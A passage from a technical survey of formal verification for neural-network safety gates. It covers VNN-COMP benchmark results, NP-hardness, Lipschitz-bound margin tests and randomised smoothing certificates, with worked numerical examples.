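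*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen trained specifically for certified robustness. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 (5%) timed out, but the rate varied from 1.3% to 14.3% between networks.

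Two of the six networks use the same small images and the same ε but differ in width. The narrower network was certified correct on 66.0% of images, with 6.6% undecided, compared with 60.3% and 14.3% for the wider one. If every undecided image were robust, the totals would be 72.6% for the narrower network and 74.6% for the wider one, so it is unknown which is more robust. The verifier may have certified as few as 81% of the images on which the wider network is robust, missing the rest only because it ran out of time.

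### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies a given set of affine constraints on its inputs and outputs. In a safety check, such an input is a violation. A claimed violation is easy to confirm, because knowing which units are active reduces the problem to one linear program, but finding one is as hard as the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to confirm.

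The proof that exact verification is NP-hard encodes 3-SAT problems as networks. A 3-SAT problem asks whether variables can be set to true (1) or false (0) so that every clause holds, where a clause lists three conditions and holds if at least one is met. The clause "p or q or not r" fails only when p = 0, q = 0 and r = 1. The unit ReLU(r − p − q) outputs 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven, so the sum of such units is zero exactly when all clauses hold. The network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, but ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero on that interval only at 0 and 1. Requiring a second output, the sum of these terms over all inputs, to be zero therefore excludes fractional values. A verifier that was fast on all such networks could solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

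The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, includes a set of test problems built in this way. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 100 networks made from random puzzles, half of them solvable, with up to 100 variables. Each network has a single hidden layer, so a network doesn't have to be deep to be hard to verify.

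The theorem concerns the worst case over all networks and implies little about any particular trained one. The puzzle networks need one input per variable, whereas many controllers have only a few inputs. With a fixed number of inputs and one hidden layer, the number of regions grows only polynomially with the number of units. Some architectures are also easier to verify, such as the "two-level lattice" networks included in the competition, for which fast specialised algorithms exist. The theorem also gives no reason to doubt an answer that a verifier has produced.

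Even a small or well-behaved function can be hard to verify. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more units that can change state over the box. This makes a true property harder to prove. Developers can therefore partly control how hard a network is to verify, and several of the competition's networks were trained with methods meant to make verification easier.

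### ACAS Xu, from days to seconds

The aircraft collision-avoidance networks became the field's standard test. Each network has six hidden layers and about 13,000 parameters. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties to check on them. Researchers now check the first four on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems. In the early work, some problems took seconds, others took days, and some runs never finished.

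VNN-COMP allows 116 seconds per problem. In 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues, three tools solved all 186 problems, proving 139 properties and finding violations of the other 47. Four more solved at least 95% without a penalty. A verifier also finds faults in a network, since each violation comes with a concrete input that an engineer can replay.

Kaulen wrote the entrant SuperSimple as a deliberately plain baseline. It runs an attack and a bounding pass but never splits, so its results help show what splitting contributes. On ACAS Xu it found 38 of the 47 violations but proved only 54 of the 139 true properties. An incomplete backend of this type would have failed to certify the other 85, even though they hold. The ACAS Xu properties cover large parts of the input space, where many units can change state, and a single pass should do better on a small ball around one reading.

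ACAS Xu properties also suit exact verification because a property, once proved, holds for every input in its region, so the developer only has to prove it once, before the aircraft flies. A gate that checks each new reading has to run the verifier every time. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN needed 5.6 seconds to start up and solve a trivial problem. A program that stayed loaded would avoid most of that delay, but a limit of 116 seconds is still far too long for a robot's control loop.

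### The competition results

The rules of VNN-COMP are designed to make tools comparable. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets a time limit for each problem, and these limits normally add up to at most six hours. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer, gets none for a timeout or "unknown", and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

In 2025 the main track had 16 benchmarks and seven ranked tools. α,β-CROWN came first with 2,575 problems solved, followed by NeuralSAT with 2,437 and PyRAT with 2,092. Kaulen and colleagues observed that the best tools were converging on one design that combines linear bounds with splitting and runs on a graphics processor. In 2026 the main track grew to 24 benchmarks, with 467 networks, 3,373 problems and an average time limit of about 140 seconds. α,β-CROWN won again with 3,164 problems solved (94%),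 while PyRAT solved 79% and NeuralSAT 78%. The benchmarks changed between the two years, so the totals can't be used to measure progress.

The overall share hides large differences between benchmarks.

| Benchmark (2026) | Parameters | Inputs | Time per problem | Best tool solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Collins RUL, remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | about 6 min on average | 62 of 62 |
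| cGAN, generated images of a vehicle ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | about 17 min on average | 20 of 21 |
| CORA, image classification | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 to 3,072 | 30 s on average | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100, image classification | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |

The number of parameters is evidently a poor guide to difficulty. The cGAN networks are the largest in the table, yet all but one of their problems were solved, probably because they have only five inputs to split and the boxes are small. That is encouraging for controllers that take a few physical quantities as input, but less so for those that take camera images directly. The competition also included Kaulen's certified classifiers, with 60 problems that he selected to include many slow ones. The best tool solved 38 of them.

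These shares don't estimate how a verifier would perform on an average decision, because the proposers of several image benchmarks removed every problem that a single bounding pass could prove, to keep the contest interesting. This selection particularly disadvantages SuperSimple. Over the whole main track, SuperSimple found 1,007 violations and proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 violations and proved 1,982 properties. Even so, the contrast suggests that ordinary attacks find most of the violations that verifiers find, and that verifiers' extra machinery mainly produces proofs.

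### When verifiers disagree

If two tools that implement sound and complete algorithms disagree, at least one implementation is wrong. The organisers usually have no independent knowledge of the correct answer, so they require a tool that reports a violation to supply an input that breaks the property when they run the network on it.

This rule was awkward to apply in 2025 because rounding made some violating inputs break the property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the results twice. They counted 62 incorrect results when a counterexample had to break the property exactly, and 495 when it could fall short by up to one millionth, because borderline counterexamples then contradicted other tools' proofs. SobolBox accounted for 437 of these. It reports "verified" on the basis of samples and an optimiser's search, and its developer describes those verdicts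 as unsound. α,β-CROWN had no incorrect results under either rule.

For 2026 the organisers stopped counting borderline counterexamples against another tool's proof. They still recorded 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. Agate, a newcomer, had 955, which its developer blames largely on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. These totals combine wrong verdicts with missing or invalid counterexamples, which affect a gate very differently. A false report of a violation makes the gate refuse unnecessarily, whereas a false "verified" can make it allow something it should refuse.

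The count also misses an error when a tool wrongly reports a proof and no competitor finds the violation. The logic puzzle benchmark and SoundnessBench address this by using problems with known answers. SoundnessBench's networks contain violations deliberately hidden from standard attacks.

The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, makes the matter somewhat more urgent. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, and it solved 3,108 problems without a recorded error. But the guarantee a gate gets from any verifier is only as good as the verifier's code, and the competition tests that code on a few thousand problems. Ladner and colleagues suggest a longer-term goal of requiring tools to output a proof with each "verified" answer. A much simpler program could then check the proof, so the gate would no longer depend on the verifier being free of bugs.

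## Lipschitz bounds and the margin they require

An exact verifier has to search the whole ball around every new reading. A Lipschitz backend computes L, a proven limit on how fast the gate's score can change, only once, before the gate goes into use. Each decision then takes one run of the gate and one comparison. Delattre and colleagues measured 7 to 17 milliseconds per decision for this test, including one run for every discrete state on the list. A mixed-integer verifier took about 1,700 milliseconds on the same gate.

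The test draws no random samples, so its answers carry no error probability. Randomised smoothing has a small chance of issuing a wrong certificate at each decision, and the chance of at least one wrong certificate grows over a long deployment. Brau and colleagues consider networks with a known L the most efficient way yet found to guarantee robustness. The drawback is that the test certifies a decision only if the gate's score is high enough, and many safe decisions may fall short.

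### The margin test

Let h be the gate's score, positive for "allow", and suppose that |h(x′) − h(x)| ≤ L·‖x′ − x‖ for all inputs x and x′. The backend allows the action when h(x) > L·ε.

1. Take any x′ in the ball, so that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.
2. The score can fall by at most L times this distance, so h(x′) ≥ h(x) − L·ε.
3. If h(x) > L·ε, the right-hand side is positive, and therefore h(x′) > 0.

The gate therefore approves every input in the ball. The proof works for any number of layers or inputs. The score also gives a certified radius, h(x)/L, so one run of the gate is enough to apply the test for every ε. If labels can be wrong too, the backend runs the gate on each listed discrete state and applies the test to the lowest score.

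The test is sound for the gate but not complete. If the score is below L·ε, then L is too large, or the score too small, to rule out an input in the ball that makes the score negative, but there may be no such input.

The score and L are hard to interpret separately, because doubling every score also doubles L and leaves the decisions unchanged. Brau and colleagues illustrate this with one image and two classifiers. ResNet-56, an ordinary network, gives its chosen class a lead of 10.2 points, but the lead vanishes within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have L = 1 has a much smaller lead, but its certified radius for the same image is about 0.24.

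### Controllers that choose among several actions

Some controllers score every available action and take the highest-scoring one. A certificate for that choice must show that no other action can score higher for any input in the ball.

Let F be the list of scores, and let L limit how far the whole list can move, measured as straight-line distance. The lead of the chosen action y over a rival j is F_y − F_j. This is the weighted sum of the scores with weight 1 on y, −1 on j and 0 elsewhere. The weights form a vector of length √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the lead changes by at most √2·L·‖x′ − x‖. The choice therefore stays the same within the radius

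r = (F_y − the highest other score) / (√2·L).

With L = 1 and scores of 2.0, 1.4 and 0.3, the lead is 0.6 and the radius is 0.6/√2 ≈ 0.42. The divisor is √2 because two scores cannot both move by a full unit when the whole list moves by one unit. A cruder argument, which lets the two leading scores each move by the full L·‖x′ − x‖ in opposite directions, gives a divisor of 2 and a radius of 0.30.

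Brau and colleagues give the general form, in which the divisor is L·2^(1/q), where inputs and scores are measured in the p-norm and 1/p + 1/q = 1. The divisor is √2·L for straight-line distance (p = 2) and 2·L when distance is the largest change in any one coordinate (p = ∞). A gate compares a single score with zero, so its test does not need the factor 2^(1/q).

### Multiplying the layer norms

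The simplest way to find L is to treat each layer separately. The Lipschitz constant of a layer that computes Wx + b is the spectral norm ‖W‖, the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. The constant b cancels when one output is subtracted from another. A ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, because its outputs are never further apart than its inputs. If one layer stretches a difference by at most L1 and the next by at most L2, together they stretch it by at most L1·L2, so the product of the layer norms is a valid L. Computing it requires only one norm per layer, even for a large network.

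The product is sometimes exact. The gate with two hidden units from the previous section,

score = 2.8 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2),

has two layers of norm √2, so L = 2. At the reading (0, 0), the certified radius is 2.8/2 = 1.4, which is the gate's true margin.

Usually, however, the product is too large. Consider an even smaller gate with one input:

score = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = 1 − |x|.

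This gate allows readings between −1 and 1, and its score never changes faster than its input, so its true Lipschitz constant is 1. The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which has length √2·|x|, so its norm is √2. The second layer subtracts both hidden values from 1 and also has norm √2. Multiplying the norms gives a Lipschitz bound of 2. At x = 0 the score is 1, so the certified radius is 0.5, half the true margin of 1.

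The second layer amplifies a change by its maximum factor of √2 only if both hidden values rise together. This never happens, because one of the first layer's outputs falls whenever the other rises. The product of the layer bounds combines the worst case of each layer even when the two cannot occur together, and the error compounds with depth. If ten blocks each had this twofold error, the product would be 1,024 times too large.

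Programs often compute the layer norms with the power method, which applies W repeatedly to a trial vector until the vector lines up with the direction of greatest stretch. Each estimate is the stretch of one vector, so it can't exceed the true norm and is usually below it. For example, a layer that multiplies x1 by 2 and x2 by 1.9 has norm 2, but the estimate from the starting direction (1, 1) is 1.95. Using this value for L would make the certified radius 2.5% too large, and the certificate would no longer be sound. Brau and colleagues suggest Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above.

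### Semidefinite bounds

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks, as ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) note in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*. Computing an upper bound that accounts for how the layers interact takes less computation. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) proposed LipSDP for this purpose in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. It solves a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix built from the unknowns must have no positive eigenvalue.

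LipSDP uses only one fact about each activation function, the range of its slopes. A straight line through any two points on the graph of a ReLU has a slope between 0 and 1, and the same is true of the smooth functions tanh and sigmoid. If a unit's input changes by Δz and its output by Δh, then Δh has the same sign as Δz (or is zero) and is no larger in size. Both conditions fit into one inequality:

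Δh·(Δz − Δh) ≥ 0.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, classifies LipSDP as a convex relaxation. Like the triangles in the previous section, the inequality allows every pair of values that can occur, along with some that cannot.

Take a network with one hidden layer, input weights W0 and output weights W1. Then Δz = W0·Δx, and the output changes by Δf = W1·Δh. Give every unit i a non-negative weight ti, and look for a number ρ such that, for every Δx and Δh,

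‖Δf‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² + 2·Σ ti·Δhi·(Δzi − Δhi) ≤ 0.

For changes that the network can really produce, the sum is never negative. The inequality then forces ‖Δf‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖², so √ρ is a valid L. The left-hand side is quadratic in Δx and Δh, and it is never positive exactly when the matrix

[ −ρI, W0ᵀT ; TW0, W1ᵀW1 − 2T ]

has no positive eigenvalue. Here T is the diagonal matrix of the weights ti, and the semicolon starts the second row of blocks. The entries are linear in ρ and T, so a standard solver can find the smallest possible ρ.

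For the gate 1 − |x|, setting both weights and ρ to 1 turns the left-hand side into

−(Δx − Δh1 + Δh2)²,

which is never positive. LipSDP therefore proves L = 1, the exact value, where the product of norms gave 2. The improvement comes from the sign information in the slope inequality, which excludes a simultaneous rise in h1 and h2.

Fazlyab and colleagues also let T link pairs of units, and reported that the resulting bounds nearly matched the true constant. The links assume that if one unit's input rises more than another's, its output rises at least as much. This is false for ReLU units. If one unit's input goes from −1 to 0 and another's goes from 0 to 0.5, the first input rises more, but the first output stays at 0 while the second rises by 0.5. Ul Abdeen and colleagues keep T diagonal because other researchers had reported counterexamples. The diagonal version is sound, but the near-perfect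 figures for the linked version can't be used to judge how tight the diagonal version is.

The time needed to solve the semidefinite program grows with the cube of the number of hidden units, so doubling the units makes it take about eight times as long. In a deep network, the matrix for the diagonal version connects only neighbouring layers. In *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) use this kind of structure to replace the one large constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones. Even with such advances, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) rates LipSDP methods as much less scalable than the product of norms.

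Ul Abdeen and colleagues compared three methods that bound L during training, using ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection.

| Training method | How it bounds L | Bound | Accuracy | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo | product of layer norms | 195,633 | 35.5% | 36 minutes | 5.3 GB |
| LipDiff | semidefinite bound, solved as an eigenvalue problem | 52,546 | 66% | 8.2 hours | 116.8 GB |
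| RS-LMI | one randomly compressed constraint per layer | 65,464 | 63% | 26 minutes | 5.4 GB |

Each method was used to train a separate network, so the table doesn't show how much the bounds would differ on the same network. RS-LMI, the paper's own proposal, is fast because it returns to multiplying layer norms. It also checks each norm only on randomly chosen directions, which may not include the direction of greatest stretch, so its bound holds only with high probability.

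All three bounds are far too large for certification. With L = 52,546 and ε = 0.1, the chosen class would need a lead of more than 7,400 points, but the lead in Brau and colleagues' ResNet-56 example was 10.2. A network of this size therefore has to be built for certification from the start, because a better bound on an ordinary network is not enough.

### A bound for one ball

The proof of the margin test compares x only with points in the ball, so L only has to hold there. A local bound can be much smaller than a global one, because a network may be steep in one region and flat in another.

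In the gate with L = 2 above, both hidden units are off at the reading (−2, 0), and the nearest point where one would switch on is 1.414 away. If ε = 1.41, the score is 2.8 throughout the ball and the local constant is zero, so the gate can safely allow the action. The global test rejects it because the test requires a score above 2.82.

However, every new reading needs a new bound. The backend must work out which units can switch within the ball and limit the slope accordingly, much as a verifier does in its bounding step. This takes more computation than one ordinary run of the gate, so the method loses much of its speed. Fazlyab and colleagues mention a method that takes less computation by sampling slopes at random points near the input, but it can miss the steepest slope and so does not guarantee an upper bound.

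Local bounds help most when the global bound is loose. Delattre and colleagues computed a certified local bound of about 0.98 for gates built to have L = 1. At ε = 0.10, this lowers the required score only from 0.100 to 0.098, which is hardly worth the extra computation.

### Networks built to be 1-Lipschitz

The usual approach is to keep every layer's Lipschitz constant at most 1, so that the product is at most 1 however deep the network is. Orthogonal matrices are a natural choice for the weights. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, so it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. Because an orthogonal matrix stretches no direction more than another, using one removes one reason the product is a loose bound.

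Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways of imposing the constraint. One is to add a penalty, (β/2)·‖WᵀW − I‖² summed over all matrix entries, to the training loss. This is easy, but training then balances the penalty against the task, so the weight matrices end up only roughly orthogonal. Their norms may exceed 1, so a sound certificate has to use a proven bound on the actual norms.

A stricter approach builds the constraint into the formula for the weights. Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and the layer uses W = exp(θ − θᵀ), where exp is the matrix exponential. The matrix θ − θᵀ changes sign when transposed, and the exponential of any such matrix is orthogonal. With two inputs, θ − θᵀ has one free number, and W is the rotation by that angle. The layer can't stretch distances between inputs, whatever the angle.

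Alternatively, the training algorithm can keep W orthogonal. It starts from an orthogonal matrix, removes the part of each update that would take W out of the set of orthogonal matrices, and moves W along that curved set.

These constructions slow training, but afterwards the developer can compute W once and store it, so a layer of ordinary weighted sums takes no more computation to run than an unconstrained one. This suits controllers and gates that read a few physical quantities. Convolutional layers, which apply the same small pattern of weights across an image, are harder to handle. Many constructions for them need a Fourier transform and its inverse in every layer, even after training. Brau and colleagues know of no algorithm that keeps convolution weights 1-Lipschitz by moving directly along the constraint set.

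LipNeXt, a 2026 design that replaces convolutions with shifts and orthogonal matrices, extends Lipschitz certification to billion-parameter models, so size is no longer the main obstacle. The more serious obstacle is attention, the operation at the core of language models. Attention multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input, so its slope can grow without limit, as the slope of x² does, and no finite global L exists. Replacements with a finite constant are available, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

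A score with a Lipschitz bound of 1 may never reach a slope of 1. To build the gate 1 − |x| from ReLU units with layer norms of 1, a developer must divide each of its two layers by √2, which makes the score (1 − |x|)/2. The decisions stay the same, but the score is only half the true margin, and the margin test still uses L = 1.

### Two sources of slack

Delattre and colleagues show how the margin that the test requires splits into the soundness floor and two kinds of slack. Let L_cert be the certified constant, and let L_emp be an estimate, from measured changes in the score, of the gate's actual constant. Dividing the score by L_emp turns it into an estimate of distance. The amount by which this estimate falls short of the true margin m is

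δ = m − h/L_emp.

1. The backend allows the action when h > L_cert·ε.
2. Dividing by L_emp gives h/L_emp > ε·L_cert/L_emp.
3. By the definition of δ, h/L_emp equals m − δ. The condition is therefore m > ε·L_cert/L_emp + δ.
4. Separating out the floor gives

m > ε + ε(L_cert/L_emp − 1) + δ.

The middle term is the slack from a loose constant. It is zero when the certified constant equals the actual one, and otherwise grows in proportion to ε. The last term is the slack from the gate's underestimate of the margin. It does not depend on ε but can vary between inputs. If the gate overestimates the margin, δ is negative, and the total slack is also negative when δ outweighs the middle term.

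A poor estimate of L_emp does not affect safety, because the backend never uses it. The error changes the sizes of the two terms, but the final inequality still holds for the same decisions.

Two gates for the example rule each isolate one of the two terms. The half-margin gate has the score h = m/2, like the ReLU gate just described. The offset gate has h = m − 0.12, so its score changes by the same amount as the margin but is always 0.12 too low. The input error is still ε = 0.10.

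| Point | Margin | Half-margin gate, L_cert = 1 | Offset gate, L_cert = 1 | Half-margin gate, L_cert = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.200, allow | 0.28, allow | 0.200, refuse |
| B | 0.25 | 0.125, allow | 0.13, allow | 0.125, refuse |
| C | 0.15 | 0.075, refuse | 0.03, refuse | 0.075, refuse |
| D | 0.05 | 0.025, refuse | −0.07, refuse | 0.025, refuse |
| Score must exceed | | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
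| Margin must exceed | | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

With L_cert = 1, both gates allow A and B but refuse C, even though C is safe over the whole ball. Both have coverage of 2 of 3, but for different reasons. The half-margin gate has an actual constant of 0.5, so all its slack, 0.10 × (1/0.5 − 1) = 0.10, comes from the constant. The offset gate's constant is exact, and its slack is the 0.12 it subtracts.

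Proving that the half-margin gate's Lipschitz constant is 0.5 would reduce the required margin to 0.10 and allow C without changing the gate. A similar proof would not help the offset gate, which needs retraining.

A looser bound can sharply reduce coverage. If the developer can prove only L_cert = 2 for the half-margin gate, the slack rises to 0.30 and the required margin to 0.40. Even A, whose margin is exactly 0.40, fails the strict inequality, so coverage drops to zero. This bound is four times the actual constant, and much larger errors can build up in a deep network.

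### Do constrained networks fit less well?

Limiting L excludes most of the functions that an unconstrained network could learn, and can reduce accuracy. In ul Abdeen and colleagues' experiments on an artificial task with two inputs, ordinary training reached 96.0% accuracy with a certified Lipschitz constant of 339. Training with a joint constraint on all the layers reduced the constant to 35, but accuracy fell to 91.2%. On handwritten digits, the same method reduced the constant from 141 to 9.8, and accuracy rose slightly from 96.5% to 97.1%. A limit on L can therefore reduce accuracy more on a low-dimensional task, which many controllers face, than on a high-dimensional one.

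Delattre and colleagues saw a larger gap on their server data, where a constrained gate classified 83% of readings correctly and an unconstrained network 99.9%. Yet the constrained gate, with its certificate, allowed every decision that was safe over the whole perturbation set and no others. All its errors must therefore have been on readings that a sound backend has to refuse, so ordinary accuracy can overstate how much the constraint reduces performance.

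In principle, the Lipschitz constraint allows any decision boundary. A gate's decision depends only on the sign of its score, and the signed distance to the boundary (positive on the safe side, negative on the unsafe side) has the right sign everywhere and a Lipschitz constant of 1. The constraint does rule out high scores close to the boundary, where they would be misleading.

Whether a network can represent that score depends on its architecture. ReLU layers with norms of at most 1 produced only half of 1 − |x|. GroupSort, an activation function that sorts its inputs in small groups, can produce all of it. If the first layer outputs (x, −x)/√2, sorting gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and a second layer of norm 1 can subtract the second value from the first and divide by √2 to recover |x|. Residual layers, which add a correction to their own input, can do the same with a ReLU because x − 2·ReLU(x)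 equals −|x|.

General theorems support these examples. According to Brau and colleagues, Anil and co-workers proved that norm-constrained GroupSort networks can approximate any Lipschitz function, though for a different norm from the straight-line distance that most certificates use. Murari and co-workers proved that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, such as a gate. The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but they do not guarantee that training will find them.

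#### Training for a larger score

Ordinary training may stop improving a decision once its sign is right, although the certificate needs a score above L·ε. A suitable loss (the quantity that training minimises) can ask for this directly. For a safe example, the hinge loss is

max(0, L·ε − h).

The half-margin gate would have no loss at A or B but a loss of 0.025 at C, so training would push the score at C upwards. Similarly, the loss penalises unsafe examples that score above −L·ε.

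The loss cannot reach zero everywhere, because a safe example and an unsafe one less than 2ε apart would need scores that differ by more than the constraint permits. Training must then give up margin at one or both, so Brau and colleagues describe these losses as ways of allocating a fixed margin budget. GloRo adds a "not certified" class, which is predicted whenever the top class's lead is too small, and then trains the classifier in the usual way. Logit annealing, a newer loss, reduces the reward for examples that already have ample margin, so that training concentrates on the others. Settings that favour large radii improve certified accuracy at those radii but lower ordinary accuracy.

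More training data also helps. According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. Labelling more data by hand is expensive. But if the safety rule is a program that an exact backend doesn't support, for example because its boundary is curved, a developer can still use the program to label as many examples as needed.

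#### Rescaling the inputs

Delattre and colleagues multiply the numerical inputs by a factor c before passing them to a 1-Lipschitz gate. The score can then change c times as fast with respect to the original inputs, so the certified Lipschitz constant becomes c. They use c = 4 on the server data.

Rescaling helps in training. Delattre and colleagues found that when the factor was too small, the gate could not resolve the numerical inputs finely enough and misplaced the boundary. Rescaling does not make the test easier to pass, because the score that the gate must exceed also rises from ε to c·ε.

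Failing to adjust the constant L_cert would make the certificate invalid. Suppose training with c = 4 produced a score of four times the margin. D, with a margin of 0.05, would score 0.20, and C would score 0.60. The correct test requires a score above 0.40, so C passes and D fails. With L_cert left at 1, the test would require only 0.10 and would wrongly pass D.

The factor also needs testing on separate data. In one run on artificial data, a factor of 2 fitted the rule so badly that 10% of the certified approvals were false allows. On another set of rules, factors of 4 or more increased coverage but caused false allows when two labels could be wrong. In both cases the certificates were valid for the trained gates, but the gates did not match the rules. Delattre and colleagues therefore chose the factor on half of their data and confirmed that no false allows occurred on the other half.

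#### Gates trained as signed distances

A developer can also train the gate so that its score changes at a rate of exactly 1 near the boundary, in the direction of steepest change. Brau and colleagues call such networks signed distance classifiers. A smooth score with this property equals the signed distance near its own boundary, so the certified radius there equals the distance to the nearest input that would change the decision. Training the half-margin gate this way would raise its actual Lipschitz constant from 0.5 to 1 and make its certified radius exact.

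Training for unit slope would not improve the offset gate, because its score already changes at a rate of 1. The score is an exact signed distance to a boundary that lies 0.12 inside the true one. Such training ensures that a gate's score correctly measures distance from the gate's own boundary, but whether that boundary is in the right place depends on how well the gate has learned the safety rule.

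## Randomised smoothing and its sampling confidence

Because randomised smoothing needs only the gate's decisions, it works for any architecture and can certify models that the other two methods can't. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* obtains certificates for *LLaVA-Guard*, a vision-language model that classifies combinations of text and images as safe or unsafe. The model uses attention, which has no finite Lipschitz constant, and is far too large for an exact verifier. On ImageNet, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, report that a smoothed ResNet was correct and certified at radius 0.14 on 56.1% of images. They quote 35.0% for a 2023 method that needs only one pass and no sampling. That method used a different architecture, so the difference is not due to smoothing alone.

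### The smoothed gate

Let g(x) be 1 if the trained gate allows the action at x, and 0 if it refuses. Smoothing replaces this decision with a score,

p(x) = the probability that g(x + η) = 1,

where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every component. The smoothed gate allows the action when p(x) is at least a threshold τ. A majority vote corresponds to τ = 0.5. Delattre and colleagues use σ = 0.10 and τ = 0.90, so nine noisy copies in ten must be safe.

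The trained gate can jump from "allow" to "refuse" at a boundary, but p changes gradually, because two nearby inputs produce almost the same collection of noisy copies. A theorem that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 gives the exact limit on this change. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z, and let Φ⁻¹, the probit function, be its inverse. For every x′ within a distance r of x,

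p(x′) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(x)) − r/σ).

For example, a score of 0.99 has a probit of 2.33. An error of length σ lowers the probit by at most 1, to 1.33, so the score stays above 0.90. With a majority vote, the decision holds up to the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p(x)). *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) starts from this form of the radius.

### Why a half-space is the worst case

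The proof looks for the gate whose score falls fastest, among all gates with the same score at x.

1. Fix an error δ of length r. For any point z, let t be the distance from x to z measured along δ. Noise centred at x + δ produces z more or less often than noise centred at x, by the factor exp((r·t − r²/2)/σ²). This factor increases with t and depends on nothing else about z.
2. Let H be the half-space where t ≤ c, with c = σ·Φ⁻¹(p(x)). Noise centred at x lands in H with probability Φ(c/σ) = p(x). A gate that allows exactly the points of H therefore has the same score at x as g.
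3. Let A be the set of points that g allows. A and H are equally probable under noise centred at x, so the part of A outside H is as probable as the part of H outside A.
4. Now move the centre to x + δ. The factor is larger at every point outside H than at any point inside it, so the part of A outside H becomes at least as probable as the part of H outside A. The score of g at x + δ is therefore at least that of the half-space gate.
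5. Under the moved noise, t has mean r instead of 0. H then has probability Φ((c − r)/σ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(x)) − r/σ), which is the bound.

Step 4 is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing. The half-space gate attains the bound, so no backend can improve on it using only p(x). Delattre, Caillon and colleagues certify larger radii by also assuming a Lipschitz constant for the network under the noise, but this requires information that is not available for a black-box gate. The bound does not depend on the number of inputs, although that number matters again when the perturbation set is a box instead of a ball.

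The theorem also connects smoothing to the Lipschitz margin test. Write s(x) = Φ⁻¹(p(x)) for the score on the probit scale. The theorem becomes s(x′) ≥ s(x) − ‖x′ − x‖/σ, and exchanging x and x′ gives the same inequality in the other direction. Therefore

|s(x′) − s(x)| ≤ ‖x′ − x‖/σ.

The probit of the smoothed score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the original gate. A smoothing backend applies the margin test with L = 1/σ to the score s(x) − Φ⁻¹(τ). The backend has to estimate p(x), because it cannot be computed exactly for a black box.

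### From votes to a decision

Delattre and colleagues use the following procedure, by default with M = 2,000 samples and an error probability of α = 0.001.

1. Draw M independent noise vectors and add each one to the observed input.
2. Run the gate on every noisy copy and count the safe votes, K.
3. Compute the Clopper–Pearson lower bound p_low. This is the score at which K or more safe votes would occur with probability exactly α.
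4. Subtract ε/σ from Φ⁻¹(p_low), and allow the action if the result is at least Φ⁻¹(τ).

Step 3 accounts for sampling error by setting a lower bound, p_low, on the true score. If the true score were below p_low, the gate would produce at least as many safe votes as observed with probability less than α. The bound therefore exceeds the true score in at most a fraction α of repetitions. It comes directly from the binomial distribution, so it holds for any M without approximation.

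If labels can also be wrong, the backend runs this procedure for each listed discrete state and gives each run an equal share of α. The probability that at least one bound is too high is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, so it stays below α.

### The slack with unlimited samples

Suppose the trained gate reproduces a flat boundary exactly, and the observed input lies at a margin m from it. A noisy copy is unsafe when the noise moves it more than m towards the boundary, so p(x) = Φ(m/σ) and s(x) = m/σ. With unlimited samples, the backend allows the action when m/σ − ε/σ ≥ Φ⁻¹(τ), that is,

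m ≥ ε + σ·Φ⁻¹(τ).

The last term is the slack. Since Φ⁻¹(0.90) = 1.282, it is 0.128 for σ = 0.10, and a decision needs a margin of 0.228 when ε = 0.10. The four points of the example rule give these results:

| Point | Margin | Smoothed score | Lowest score guaranteed in the ball | Decision at τ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.99997 | 0.999 | allow |
| B | 0.25 | 0.994 | 0.933 | allow |
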